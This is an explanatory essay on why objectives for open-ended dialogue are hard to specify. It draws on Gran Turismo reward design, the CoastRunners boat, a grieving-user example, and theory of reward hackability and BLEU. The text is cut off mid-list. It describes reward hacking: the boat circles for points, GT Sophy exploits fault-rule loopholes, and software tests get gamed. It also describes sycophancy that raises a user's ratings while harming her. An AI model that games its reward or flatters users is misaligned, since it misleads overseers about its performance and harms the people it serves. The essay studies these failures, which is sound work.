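# Objectives for open-ended dialogue: why they are hard to write, and why training relies on human preferences and human text

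## How an objective is written for a racing program

A dialogue system is a program that converses with people in ordinary language. The best-known ones today, including ChatGPT and Claude, run on language models. A language model is a neural network that computes the probability of each possible next word, or fragment of a word, in a text. It writes by using those probabilities to choose one word after another. Developers first train the network to predict text that people wrote, then to produce replies that people prefer. Neither step uses a direct measure of how good a conversation is. Developers have no agreed measure for open-ended dialogue, which is conversation with no fixed task whose completion a program could check.

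Other programs learn from a direct measure, and racing programs are one example. Their designers could state most of the goal in metres and seconds, and they published the formulas, but there was part of the goal that they could not write down.

They used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) quotes the standard textbook by Sutton and Barto, which describes it as "learning what to do so as to maximise a numerical reward signal". A system's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action. In a racing program, the policy is a neural network that takes in the car's speed and the road ahead and outputs steering, throttle and brake commands. A language model is also a policy, with words as its actions. The reward function computes a number for what the system did, and training adjusts the policy to make the total of those numbers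 as large as possible.

Someone has to write that function. The one for DeepMind's Go program is short, giving 0 for every move, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Mathewson notes that even for Go, the designers had to choose a scoring convention, because players do not fully agree on when a game is over and who has won.

### From lap time to metres of track

The objective in racing against the clock looks almost as simple as the one in Go, since a lower lap time is better. Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out to minimise lap time in Gran Turismo, a realistic driving simulator for Sony's PlayStation. But lap time is a difficult reward to learn from because it arrives only once, at the end of the lap. A program that makes ten decisions a second has made more than a thousand by then, and it cannot tell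 from the lap time alone which of them slowed the car down.

They therefore rewarded progress along the course. At each step the program finds the point on the track's centre line nearest to the car, and the reward is the distance that point has advanced since the previous step. Progress is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer wants.

If two cars drive a 6,000-metre track at average speeds of 50 and 48 metres a second, with ten steps a second, the proxy gives the faster car 5.0 per step and the slower one 4.8. Over a full lap both get 6,000, because the steps add up to the length of the track, so the plain total over a lap does not favour speed. Over a fixed time the faster car gets more, such as 5,000 in 100 seconds compared with 4,800 for the slower one. Designers usually also discount future rewards, multiplying each by a factor slightly below one for every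 step of delay, which likewise favours the faster car. With a factor of 0.99, the discounted total for driving forever at constant speed is 5.0 / (1 − 0.99) = 500 for the faster car and 480 for the slower.

Discounting also distorts the goal. At 0.99 per step, a metre gained ten seconds from now counts for about 37 percent of a metre gained immediately, which weakens the incentive to brake now in order to leave a corner faster. Fuchs and colleagues found that cars trained on progress alone did not brake for sharp curves and ground along the walls instead. A fixed penalty for touching a wall did not fix this, because the cars either ignored it or braked to a standstill, depending on its size. A penalty that grew with the square of the car's speed worked. With that change, the trained policies beat the fastest human lap in all three combinations of car and track tested, by between 0.04 and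 0.62 seconds. Two of the three human datasets covered more than 52,000 drivers each.

### The terms of GT Sophy's reward

The progress reward became the core of Gran Turismo Sophy (GT Sophy), a larger system that Sony AI built to race against other cars. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) gives GT Sophy's reward function in full. It is a weighted sum of terms, and the engineers tuned the weights by hand for each track.

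The progress term counts metres gained along the centre line, as before, but only while the car is on the course. Otherwise the car could gain by cutting corners. A further penalty multiplies the time spent off the course by the square of the speed. One tenth of a second off the track at 180 kilometres an hour gives 0.1 × 180², or 3,240, while the same tenth of a second on the track adds 5 metres of progress. The weights matter so much because the raw numbers are this far apart. On the Le Mans track, the Circuit de la Sarthe, cars exceed 300 kilometres an hour and the squared penalty grew too large. The engineers replaced it with a penalty proportional to speed, and doubled that in the two chicanes (tight left-right bends) where cutting was easiest.

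The objective penalizes contact with a wall in the same way, by time and squared speed. The loss-of-traction term multiplies how much each of the four tyres slips, up to a limit, by the angle between the direction it slides and the direction it points. None of these penalties is in the rules for winning a time trial. They make learning easier, and they can make the driving faster as well as tidier. When the team removed the off-course penalty in a test, the car left the track more often and lapped more slowly.

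With these terms, GT Sophy learned to get round a track within a few hours, on 10 to 20 PlayStations running up to 20 cars each. Within a day or two it was faster than 95 percent of the human players in a reference dataset. Cutting the remaining tenths of a second from its lap times took another nine days or more and over 45,000 hours of driving. In July 2021, three of the world's leading players tried to beat its times while watching a "ghost" of its car on the track.

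| Track | Driver | Driver's best lap (s) | GT Sophy (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragon Trail Seaside | Emily Jones | 107.964 | 106.417 |
| Lago Maggiore | Valerio Gallo | 114.466 | 114.249 |
| Circuit de la Sarthe | Igor Fraga | 194.888 | 193.080 |

Gallo later improved his own best to 114.181 seconds, having studied the lines that GT Sophy took.

Racing against opponents required another reward term. A car rewarded only for progress learned to stay behind a fast opponent, since trying to pass risked a crash and brought little extra reward. Wurman and colleagues added a reward for gaining ground on any car within a window from 20 metres behind to 40 metres ahead, and an equal penalty for losing ground. Closing a gap from 10 metres to 8 adds 2 to the reward, and letting it open to 10 again subtracts 2. If only the gains had counted, the car could have kept earning reward by repeatedly dropping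 back and catching up, without improving its position in the race.

Four copies of GT Sophy then raced as a team against four of the best Japanese players and lost 86–70 in July 2021. After the engineers enlarged the network and revised the training, GT Sophy won the October rematch 104–52. Sony has since put the system into the commercial game Gran Turismo 7. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists version 2.1 as an opponent that players can race.

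### A measurable objective can be the wrong one

The symmetric passing term guards against a failure that has a well-known example in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described it in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Players understand that the goal is to finish quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing and used it as the reward.

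The trained boat found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass to when they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats, and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players did.

Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that the system scores well on the reward without doing what its designers intended. The learning worked, and the score was exact and easy to compute. The problem was the assumption that earning points and finishing the course go together, which holds for people because they want to finish anyway. A progress reward like the one used in Gran Turismo would have given the boat nothing for circling in the lagoon, since it would have lost on one half of the circle whatever distance it gained on the other. That remedy was available because finishing a course has its own simple measure,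 and the designers had used a different one.

### Where writing stopped

Good racing also includes sportsmanship, which the GT Sophy team found no simple way to measure. In organised races, human judges called stewards review each incident and decide who, if anyone, deserves a penalty. Small accidental contact is acceptable, but beyond that the rules are ambiguous, and stewards consider the context, including how the contact affected the other car's race. The game reports to the program that two cars have touched, but not who was at fault.

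Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes the engineers' attempts to close this gap. They began by penalising every collision, whoever caused it, and the car became timid, braking near opponents and giving way to them. To show the effect clearly, they trained one version with very large collision penalties. It pulled over, waited until everyone had gone past, and then drove alone.

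So they tried to penalise only the collisions that the car had caused. One plan was to train a classifier, a program that learns to sort cases from labelled examples, to identify the driver at fault, but they did not have enough labelled collisions. They then wrote rules of fault by hand, drawing on the data they had and on conversations with stewards. Every version had loopholes, and each time the car learned to hit opponents in ways the rules did not cover. Just over a week before the July event, it was shoving test drivers aside and blocking aggressively, and the feedback was that stewards would disqualify such cars. Wurman and colleagues also report that as they tried to model blame more accurately, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting policies much too aggressive.

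This is reward hacking again, but here the designers could not fix it by switching to a better measure. The target was the stewards' judgement, and each written rule matched their judgement only in the cases its writers had thought of. A policy in training tries a vast number of manoeuvres and keeps whatever earns reward, so it tends to find the cases they missed.

The team went back to a small penalty for any collision, regardless of fault, and added heavier penalties for clearer offences. The penalty for running into the back of another car was proportional to the square of the difference in speed, so a difference of 30 kilometres an hour drew nine times the penalty of a difference of 10. On the Sarthe track, the team added a further penalty for sideswiping or rear-ending a car on a straight, and for colliding in a curve unless the opponent had hit the program's car from behind. The small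 penalty left no loophole because it applied to every collision, but it was unfair because it also penalized the program for other drivers' mistakes.

The agents did not become timid again, as they had in the first tests, which Sony AI attributes to better driving in traffic and a better choice of training opponents. Agents trained only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions in a test race, while agents trained against aggressive opponents learned to avoid other cars altogether. The same reward function could thus produce an agent that drove too aggressively or too timidly, depending on its training opponents.

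The project also relied on human judgement to choose among trained policies. The engineers saved thousands of policies during training and filtered them by lap time and collision counts. A committee then studied the results and videos and picked the candidates that seemed most competitive and best behaved. Test drivers' impressions also counted in the final choice. People could tell which of two cars drove in a more sportsmanlike way, even though they could not write a formula for sportsmanship. The result was acceptable but not perfect. At Sarthe in October, GT Sophy received two penalties for excessive contact, while the human team received one penalty and two warnings.

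### Learning the reward from comparisons

Later work in the same game has tried to use that ability more directly. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) observe that most people would recognise a driver who wins races with good sportsmanship, but few could express the idea as a number. They give a short text instruction to a language model, which writes several candidate reward functions as code. The system trains cars on the most promising ones. A second model, which can take in video, then compares the cars two at a time, and a person comments on the winner before the next round begins. They report that the resulting cars are competitive with GT Sophy. The objective is still a formula, but it is now chosen by comparing the cars it produces instead of being tuned by hand.

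Some of what makes a race good is also a matter of taste, and a designer can let the user decide how much those qualities count. In *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026) split the Gran Turismo reward into a fixed part for the task and a variable part for style, with settings for overtaking, defending, aggressiveness and saving tyres or fuel. They train one policy across the whole range of settings, and the user chooses the settings afterwards. This works for qualities that somebody has already written into the reward as a term. For instance, reversing the tyre-wear penalty makes the car drift through corners.

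Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, learn part of the Gran Turismo reward from preference comparisons, which are judgements that one of two examples is better. They first showed how hard it is to set reward weights by hand. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners, all with advanced degrees, set eight weights in the reward for a simulated moon lander. Five worked without the tool being tested, a score showing how well their reward agreed with an expert's choices, and four of them produced rewards on which the trained lander never reached the pad. The other six could see the score, and the landers trained on their rewards reached the pad in 63 percent of attempts on average, compared with 20 percent for the first group, though both groups were very small.

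That agreement score is the trajectory alignment coefficient. Ignoring ties, it is the number of pairs on which the reward function and the expert agree, minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total. If a reward matched the expert on 100 of 118 pairs, it would score (100 − 18) / 118, or about 0.69. A count changes in jumps, which makes it awkward to optimise. The new method, Soft-TAC, replaces the count with a smooth curve so that a program can adjust the weights gradually. The curve also flattens out for pairs that the reward gets badly wrong, so a few mistaken labels cannot change the weights much. Under cross-entropy, the usual training formula for preferences, such pairs continue to shift the weights.

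When the goal in Gran Turismo 7 was fast driving, Soft-TAC raised the weight on progress from the default of 1.0 to 7.0, while cross-entropy lowered it to 0.5. Cars trained on the Soft-TAC reward averaged 270.7 seconds for their best lap at Sarthe, compared with 276.0 for the default and 277.7 for cross-entropy. However, the labels came automatically from lap times, so the test involved no human preferences.

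The test of driving style did use human judgement. Experts ranked videos of races from most aggressive to most timid, without seeing any statistics, and their rankings yielded 118 pairs. When given the aggressive preferences, Soft-TAC learned a collision penalty near zero and a large reward for overtaking. When given the timid ones, it learned a collision penalty almost five times the default and no reward for overtaking. The aggressive cars collided and left the track more often than cars on the default reward, but did not finish significantly higher. The timid cars avoided these incidents but finished lower.

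A little over a hundred comparisons were enough to set two weights sensibly, but the hand-written terms for overtaking and collision speed were already in place, and every other weight stayed fixed. Since no term measures blame, these cars could not have learned the distinction that the GT Sophy team had given up on, whatever the weights.

### Demonstrations and feedback

In 2016, Clark and Amodei suggested three ways to avoid failures like the boat's. One was to transfer a common-sense reward from many similar games, though they warned that this could also go wrong. The other two take the objective directly from people, and developers of dialogue systems now use both.

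The first was learning from demonstrations, in which the system imitates how people do the task and nobody has to specify a reward. Almost every human player of CoastRunners tries to finish the course, so a system that copied them would too. The second was human feedback, in which people judge how well the system did. OpenAI thought a very small amount of feedback might have kept the boat from going in circles.

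## Why the same cannot be done for open conversation

Lap time is a usable objective for five reasons. Drivers agree that a lower time is better. The game measures the time exactly. Nothing that happens after the finish line changes the result. Engineers can restart the simulator from the same position as often as they like. The driver cannot alter the clock, so the only way to get a better time is to drive faster.

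In *Verifiability*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) lists similar requirements for any task a neural network learns by practice. The network must be able to start again and make a great many attempts, and an automatic process must be able to score each one. He implicitly assumes that people agree on the goal and that the system cannot influence whoever scores it. Neither assumption is safe in open conversation.

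### The same message from three people

Suppose someone tells a dialogue system that their mother died two weeks ago and that they are back at work, and asks how to cope there. A sympathetic reply would acknowledge the loss, mention that many people struggle to concentrate so soon after a death, and ask about the mother. A practical reply would suggest telling the manager, asking about leave, and postponing whatever can wait. A flattering reply would tell the user that few people are strong enough to be back already and that their colleagues must admire them.

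Now suppose that three people send this message, word for word.

| Sender | Situation | Best reply | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Has not talked to anyone about the death | Sympathetic | Practical | Flattering |
| Daniel | Has a supportive family, and a manager who knows nothing | Practical | Flattering | Sympathetic |
| Ines | Has arranged her leave, but must first give one presentation and doubts that she can | Flattering | Sympathetic | Practical |

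Ruth, Daniel and Ines disagree about the replies, and each may be right about their own case, whereas three drivers would agree on which of three laps was the fastest. People can also disagree when they judge the same material for the same purpose. In *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues cite a project on language tasks whose researchers agreed with one another on only 60 percent of a small set of labels.

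No instrument measures how well someone is coping, either. The system has only the text, which is identical in all three cases. It could first ask what the user wants, but grieving people do not always know. It could record whether the user comes back, but if Ruth returns the next evening, the reply may have helped her or given her a reason not to talk to anyone else.

Much of a conversation's result comes after it ends. Daniel may speak to his manager, who may be kind or may begin to doubt him. The flattery may help Ines get through her presentation, but then lead her to decide she is too strong to need the leave she arranged. The flattering reply would be scored as a success that evening, but might not be a month later.

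Developers also cannot repeat the conversation from the same starting point. Once Ruth has read one reply, she is no longer in the state in which she asked, so they cannot find out what the other two would have done for her. They can compare averages over many users, but averages hide the differences in the table. They can also have a language model play the user, but its reactions only approximate those of a real mourner, whereas a lap time in Gran Turismo is the real result because the simulator is the game itself.

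The failure of the last condition, a clock that the driver cannot influence, is harder to repair. If the user's rating is the score, the system's replies influence the person who gives it. If Ruth talks to the system every evening for a month, and it keeps telling her that strong people manage alone, she may come to believe it. She would then rate the flattering replies highly and take offence at the suggestion that she confide in a colleague. Her ratings would have gone up, but she would be worse off by the standard she held at the start. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

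An objective that penalised all influence on the user would also penalise consoling them, because consolation changes how someone sees their situation. Designers would have to separate good influence from bad, which is the judgement they were hoping to replace with a number.

### Conversations with a checkable task

Task-oriented dialogue, which is conversation with a checkable goal such as booking a flight, is much closer to a race. *PARADISE*, a 1997 paper by Walker, Litman and colleagues, proposed a way to score it, using a telephone service for train times as an example. It represents the task as a short table of attributes: departure city, arrival city, morning or evening, and departure time. If the user has to find an evening train from Turin to Milan, the correct table contains those values and the 8 p.m. departure. A dialogue succeeds to the extent that the values exchanged by the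 end match the table, regardless of how the conversation reached them.

They then correct the match rate for luck with the kappa coefficient:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the share of values that match, and P(E) is the share that would match by chance. Walker and colleagues illustrate κ with invented data for two systems. System A asks the user to confirm each detail, and 79.5 percent of its values match. System B includes the details as it understood them in its next question, and 59 percent match. P(E) is 7.9 percent for both, so κ is (0.795 − 0.079) / (1 − 0.079) = 0.777 for A and 0.555 for B.

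But A's confirmations are tedious. In the two sample dialogues, A and its user need 23 utterances to find the train, and B and its user need 10. To weigh accuracy against tedium, Walker and colleagues turn to surveys of user satisfaction and use linear regression to find the weighted sum of measures that best predicts the ratings. For 16 invented users, the result is:

Performance = 0.40 × N(κ) − 0.78 × N(repairs)

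Repairs are utterances that correct misunderstandings, and N puts the two measures on a common scale by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. B now scores higher, at 0.44 compared with −0.44, although it is less accurate and the difference is not statistically significant.

So even for train times, the program checks only whether the right information got across, and the weights come from asking people. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that the method also cannot give extra credit for finding an express train instead of a slow one. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes trials on real systems for email, voice dialling and train schedules, where the fitted formula could predict users' ratings but could not distinguish between groups of users. According to *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), researchers now use PARADISE mostly as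 a baseline, because more sophisticated chatbots are too complex for it.

A designer could write a table of attributes for the grieving user, with entries for whether the manager knows and whether leave is arranged. Daniel's conversation might fill in both, while Ruth's might leave both blank and still be the best conversation she has had in two weeks. The costs are also hard to write. Extra utterances are a nuisance in a train enquiry, but a long conversation might comfort Ruth or keep her from calling a friend, so the designer does not know whether the weight on length should be positive or negative.

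### Mathematics and code

The correct answer to an equation does not depend on who asks or what they do with it, so mathematics is well suited to verifiable rewards, meaning rewards that a program can check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper on a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a grader that compares the final answer, given in a marked box, with the known solution. A program can also check code by running it against a set of tests.

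The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a first version of its R1 model, to reason using only rule-based rewards for correct answers and the required format, without any human examples of reasoning. R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed languages. For the full R1, DeepSeek added stages of supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate chosen example replies. The last stage covered all kinds of request. In it, DeepSeek kept the rule-based rewards for reasoning problems and, for other requests, added reward models for helpfulness and safety, which are networks trained on preference comparisons to give a single reply a score.

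Verifiable rewards became a major new stage of training in 2025, according to Karpathy's review of that year (quoted in Willison, 2025). Raschka notes in *The State Of LLMs 2025* that developers applied them mainly to mathematics and code. In April 2026 Karpathy wrote, as quoted by Willison, that systems for such work had made "dramatic strides" because tests give a yes or a no, while writing is "much harder to explicitly judge". He added that businesses pay more for these abilities, so developers put most of their effort into them. Some of the gap between coding and conversation may therefore come from where companies assign their staff, though his remarks do not show how much.

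The 2025 review, in a copy on MarketNews, describes these rewards as "objective (non-gameable)" and says this allows much longer training. "Non-gameable" is too strong as a general claim. The score in CoastRunners was exact, but the boat still earned points by driving in circles. Software tests can be gamed too, because they check only the cases their writers thought of.

In the grieving user's case, a checker could confirm that the practical reply states the rules on leave correctly, but not that this was the right moment to bring them up.

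### Whether a single number can capture quality

People who call conversation "hard to specify" may mean that no single number captures its quality, that such a number exists but no program can compute it, or that a program can compute a number that stops reflecting quality once a model is trained to optimise it. The evidence for each claim is different.

In reinforcement learning, the reward hypothesis holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the conditions under which this is true. It defines a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, and between gambles over histories. For the grieving user, a history could include the conversation and the month after it. A number whose expected value matches these preferences exists if and only if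 the preferences meet four conditions from the economic theory of rational choice.

Completeness requires that, for every pair of options, a person either prefers one or finds them equally good. Suppose Ruth cannot choose between an hour of real comfort and a week of leave. If she found them equally good, adding a day of leave would make her prefer the leave. If she still cannot choose, she finds the two incomparable. Scoring each option with a number cannot represent this, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

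Transitivity rules out cycles, but the group's preferences form one even though each person in the table ranks the replies consistently. By two votes to one, the group prefers the sympathetic reply to the practical one, the practical to the flattering, and the flattering to the sympathetic. No scores for the three replies can reproduce those majorities. Averaging ratings would avoid the cycle, but someone would then have to decide how to weigh Ruth's comfort against Daniel's.

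Independence means that a preference for A over B must hold when both are mixed, in equal proportion, with the same third option. Goals with a limit can break this rule. Suppose a developer wants the most comforting replies possible, provided that no more than 1 percent contain harmful advice. Policy A scores 5 for comfort and gives harmful advice 1 percent of the time. Policy B scores 8 but gives it 2 percent of the time, so the developer must choose A. If a harmless script handles half of the conversations in either case, the rates of harmful advice fall to 0.5 and 1 percent. Both policies are then within the limit, and the developer prefers B. Bowling and colleagues use such a reversal to show that a single reward cannot always represent a goal with limits.

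Suppose a developer prefers an excellent reply to an ordinary one, and an ordinary one to a disastrous one. Continuity requires that some gamble between the excellent and disastrous replies be exactly as good to them as the ordinary reply. No such gamble exists for a developer who will accept no risk of disaster, so their preferences violate continuity.

A fifth condition applies only if the reward for each step may depend on nothing except that step. The value u of a history must then break down as:

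u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Here t is the first exchange, h is everything after it, r(t) is the reward for the exchange, and γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1. Under this formula, an early exchange can make the rest matter less, but it cannot reverse which continuation is better. Conversations often violate this condition. A practical suggestion may be the best next step after some sympathy, but after five suggestions, a sixth is probably worse than sympathy. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) had already shown that there are tasks that no step-by-step reward of this kind can express. This is a small obstacle for a language model, because the reward can depend on the whole transcript, and Bowling and colleagues show that the other four conditions are then enough.

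Having many aims therefore does not prove that no number can capture quality. Bowling and colleagues give the example of a taxi that must balance safety, timeliness and energy use. Anyone whose choices between these aims meet the four conditions has in effect put all three on one scale. The claim that no number captures quality does hold when goods are incomparable, when limits are absolute, or when the goal belongs to a group that votes. Open conversation with the public can involve all of these cases, though Daniel's own choices may well meet the four conditions.

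### Whether a program can compute the number

If there is a number for Daniel, someone still has to compute it. Bowling and colleagues give an efficient procedure for building a reward function from preferences, but the preferences have to be supplied first. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that reward functions are easy to specify in games and much harder for self-driving cars, household robots and care robots. Mathewson's explanation is that people have been writing rewards for environments they also programmed, and the real world is not one of these.

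Sometimes the record contains everything relevant, but nobody can state the rule for judging it. This was true of sportsmanship in Gran Turismo, and the tone of a condolence is similar. A network trained on people's judgements might learn such a rule without anyone writing it down.

In other cases the transcript lacks the facts, such as how Daniel's manager reacted or whether Ines took her leave, and training on transcripts cannot supply them. The developer would have to ask users like them a month later, which is possible but slow, and some would not answer. The second claim is therefore a practical one, and better models and data could partly overturn it.

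### Whether the number survives optimisation

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when it is safe to optimise a proxy. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected total of the proxy while lowering that of the true reward. Otherwise the two rewards are unhackable, and improving the proxy never lowers the expected total of the true reward.

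The paper's first example is a robot that earns 1 point each for cleaning an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable because it never reverses a true ranking, but one that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. Small changes in the true values also matter. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy that gives 1 point for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable because it ranks the attic and bedroom (2 points, truly worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone (1 point, truly worth 3).

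The robot has only eight possible plans, one for each set of rooms. A language model samples its words with probabilities that can vary continuously. For the set of all such stochastic policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards are unhackable only if one of them is constant (every policy gets the same score) or both rank all policies in the same order. The abstract mentions only the first case, but the theorem includes both.

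In a simplified version of the argument, both rewards run from 0 for the worst policy to 1 for the best, and we assume in the proxy's favour that they agree on which policies those are. Suppose the flattering reply has a true value of 0.6 and a proxy value of 0.8. A policy that sends the ideal reply with probability 0.7 and the worst possible reply otherwise has an expected value of 0.7 on both scales. Switching from this gamble to flattery raises the proxy value to 0.8 but lowers the true value to 0.6. Such a gamble exists wherever the two scales differ, so a useful proxy can avoid this problem only if it ranks every policy correctly.

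Considering only a finite list of policies helps, but considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only those that are almost free of randomness, does not. Skalse and colleagues found that for a finite list, a proxy that is neither constant nor a perfect copy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition for this result. The policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each situation) must not all lie on one line.

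The theorem concerns only whether hacking is possible. A proxy counts as hackable if it reverses the order of a single pair of policies, however small the loss. In the example above, the pair includes a policy that insults three mourners in ten, and no sensible training run would start from that policy. The definition also counts policies that are excellent by the true reward but score badly on the proxy, though training is unlikely to find them. Skalse and colleagues note that their definition may be too strict and that hackability by no means guarantees hacking. Their proof covers only finite environments and rewards that depend on the current step. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also calls the definition particularly strict, and proves its own guarantee against hacking for only two policies, the trained one and a reference.

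The definition of a hackable proxy covers both racing and conversation. Progress along the track is a hackable proxy for lap time, but the engineers could correct it because they could also measure lap time itself. In Ruth's case, the developer has no true measure to correct the proxy against. Experiments are needed to find out how much real quality falls when developers optimise a learned score, because the theorem does not establish this.

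### Karpathy's version of the problem

Karpathy made two of these claims in August 2024, in a post that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quotes. He called the reward model "just a vibe check" that gives high scores to what human raters seem to like, and asked how anyone could give an objective reward for summarising an article or telling a joke. In the full text, *RLHF is just barely RL*, he imagines training a Go program this way. Labellers say which of two board positions they like better, a reward model learns from perhaps 100,000 such comparisons, and the program learns to reach positions that the model scores highly. He expected this to fail because a position that looks good may not be winning, and because training would soon find senseless positions that the reward model happens to rate as excellent. He nevertheless wrote that an objective reward for open-ended tasks was "not in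 principle impossible".

He also wrote that nobody had convincingly demonstrated full reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain at scale. Since then, verifiable rewards have made long training runs routine in mathematics and code, where results can be checked automatically. One of his examples of a task without an objective reward, rewriting Java code in Python, arguably belongs with these domains, because a program can run equivalent tests on both versions. Jokes and summaries can't be checked this way. According to *Verifiability*, such tasks rely on imitation and whatever carries over from other training, and his April 2026 comment on writing makes the same distinction. The news site The Decoder also concluded from his later remarks that he did not consider the problem solved.

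In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach reports from a 2026 talk that Karpathy expects everything to be automatable eventually, and that verifiability mainly determines what gets automated first. Other researchers are trying to make conversation automatable sooner by having a model grade replies against a rubric, a written list of criteria.

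## The view that conversation can be measured directly

A weighted sum of hand-written terms was enough to train GT Sophy to beat champions, and many dialogue researchers have hoped that a similar sum would work for conversation. They think nobody has to define a good conversation, because several simple measures that each capture part of its quality may together capture most of it.

A formula also has practical advantages over human raters. A program can apply it to a million replies at almost no cost, whereas developers who train on human rankings must pay people to rank tens of thousands of replies for each system (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, 2023). Anyone can read the formula and object to it, and it is the same for every user. Unlike a network that has learned people's preferences, a formula has terms that engineers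 can find and rewrite when it goes wrong, as the Gran Turismo team did with the off-course penalty at Sarthe.

Some evidence suggests that partial measures of conversation can work in combination. *Learning as Conversation* (2022) describes a program that teaches its user about a topic. When rewarded only for covering information, the program lost coherence between turns and did worse than the baseline system. When rewarded only for coherence, it conveyed too little information. With both rewards, it covered somewhat less than with the coverage reward alone but was much more coherent, and it beat the baseline, at least on automatic scores.

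### Overlap with a human reply

One family of measures compares the system's reply with a reference, which is the reply that a person actually gave at that point in a recorded conversation. The best known is BLEU, which researchers in machine translation designed to compare a program's translation with a human one:

BLEU-N = b × exp((log P₁ + log P₂ + … + log P_N) / N)

P₁ is the share of the reply's words that also occur in the reference, P₂ is the share of its two-word sequences that do, and so on up to sequences of N words. The exponential of the average logarithm is the geometric mean of these shares, so the score is zero if any share is zero. The factor b lowers the score of replies shorter than the reference.

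*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which one friend asks another what to do tonight, and the other suggests a movie. The reference answer is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." A program answers "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" This is a good reply, but none of its nine words is in the reference, so P₁ is 0/9 and the BLEU score is 0.

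A shuffled version of the reference scores much higher. In "Nah, I hate something active, let's do that stuff", all nine words occur in the reference, so P₁ is 1. Five of the eight two-word sequences also occur, so P₂ is 0.625. The lengths are equal, so b is also 1, and BLEU-2 is √(1 × 0.625), or 0.79. This is close to the maximum, although the speaker now seems to hate being active.

Two good translations of the same text usually share many words because both must keep its meaning, but two good replies to the same message may not even share an opinion. To test how much this matters, Liu and colleagues asked 25 computer science volunteers to rate replies from 1 to 5. The replies were for 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from a technical help forum for the Ubuntu operating system. Each conversation had five candidate replies: one written by a person, one drawn at random, and three from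 different dialogue models. The researchers excluded two volunteers who agreed too little with the others, then computed rank correlations between the remaining ratings and each automatic measure. A correlation of 1 means that two scores put the replies in the same order, and 0 means no relation.

| Measure | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR (also matches synonyms and word stems) | 0.19 | 0.06 |
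| ROUGE-L (longest series of words in the same order) | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Average of word vectors | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| One half of the human raters against the other half | 0.95 | 0.96 |

No automatic measure correlated significantly with human judgments on the Ubuntu conversations. The BLEU-4 correlation on Twitter is also weaker evidence than it appears. Only four replies had substantial overlap with the reference in four-word sequences, and the correlation came from a small correction that lets the scores for shorter sequences slightly affect the result. When Liu and colleagues removed punctuation and common words such as "the", the Twitter correlation for BLEU-2 fell from 0.36 to 0.20, so part of the original correlation did not reflect the content of the replies.

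Word vectors are lists of numbers that place words close together if they occur in similar contexts, so measures based on them can match "film" with "movie". When one Twitter user wrote that they had never felt more sad, a model replied that it was "just so happy for you". The measures still scored this reply highly, probably because "happy" lies near "welcome", a word in the reference reply. Yet the same measures separated older dialogue models from newer ones with high statistical significance. A researcher who looked only at those results could have concluded that the measures worked.

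*The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) defends BLEU by repeating the objection that Liu and colleagues computed it reply by reply, although its designers meant it to be averaged over a whole collection of texts. Other researchers had found that BLEU matches human judgments more closely when it is computed over larger units of text. BLEU may therefore be useful for comparing two finished systems, but it is less useful for training, which requires judging which of several replies to the same message was better. The paper adds that a low score does not necessarily mean low quality, because a test set contains at most a few of the acceptable replies.

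### Three hand-written rewards

A designer can also score properties of the conversation directly, without comparing it to a reference response. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2016) did this to address a problem with imitation. Networks trained to predict the next line of dialogue tend to answer "I don't know" to almost anything, because that line is common in the data and fits most questions. When two copies of one such network talked to each other, they ended up saying "See you later" back and forth.

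Li and colleagues gave each turn a reward with three terms.

- **Ease of answering.** They listed eight dull replies, such as "I have no idea", and used a network trained by imitation to compute how probable each was as an answer to the turn. The reward is minus the average log probability per word, so a turn earns more if dull answers to it are unlikely.
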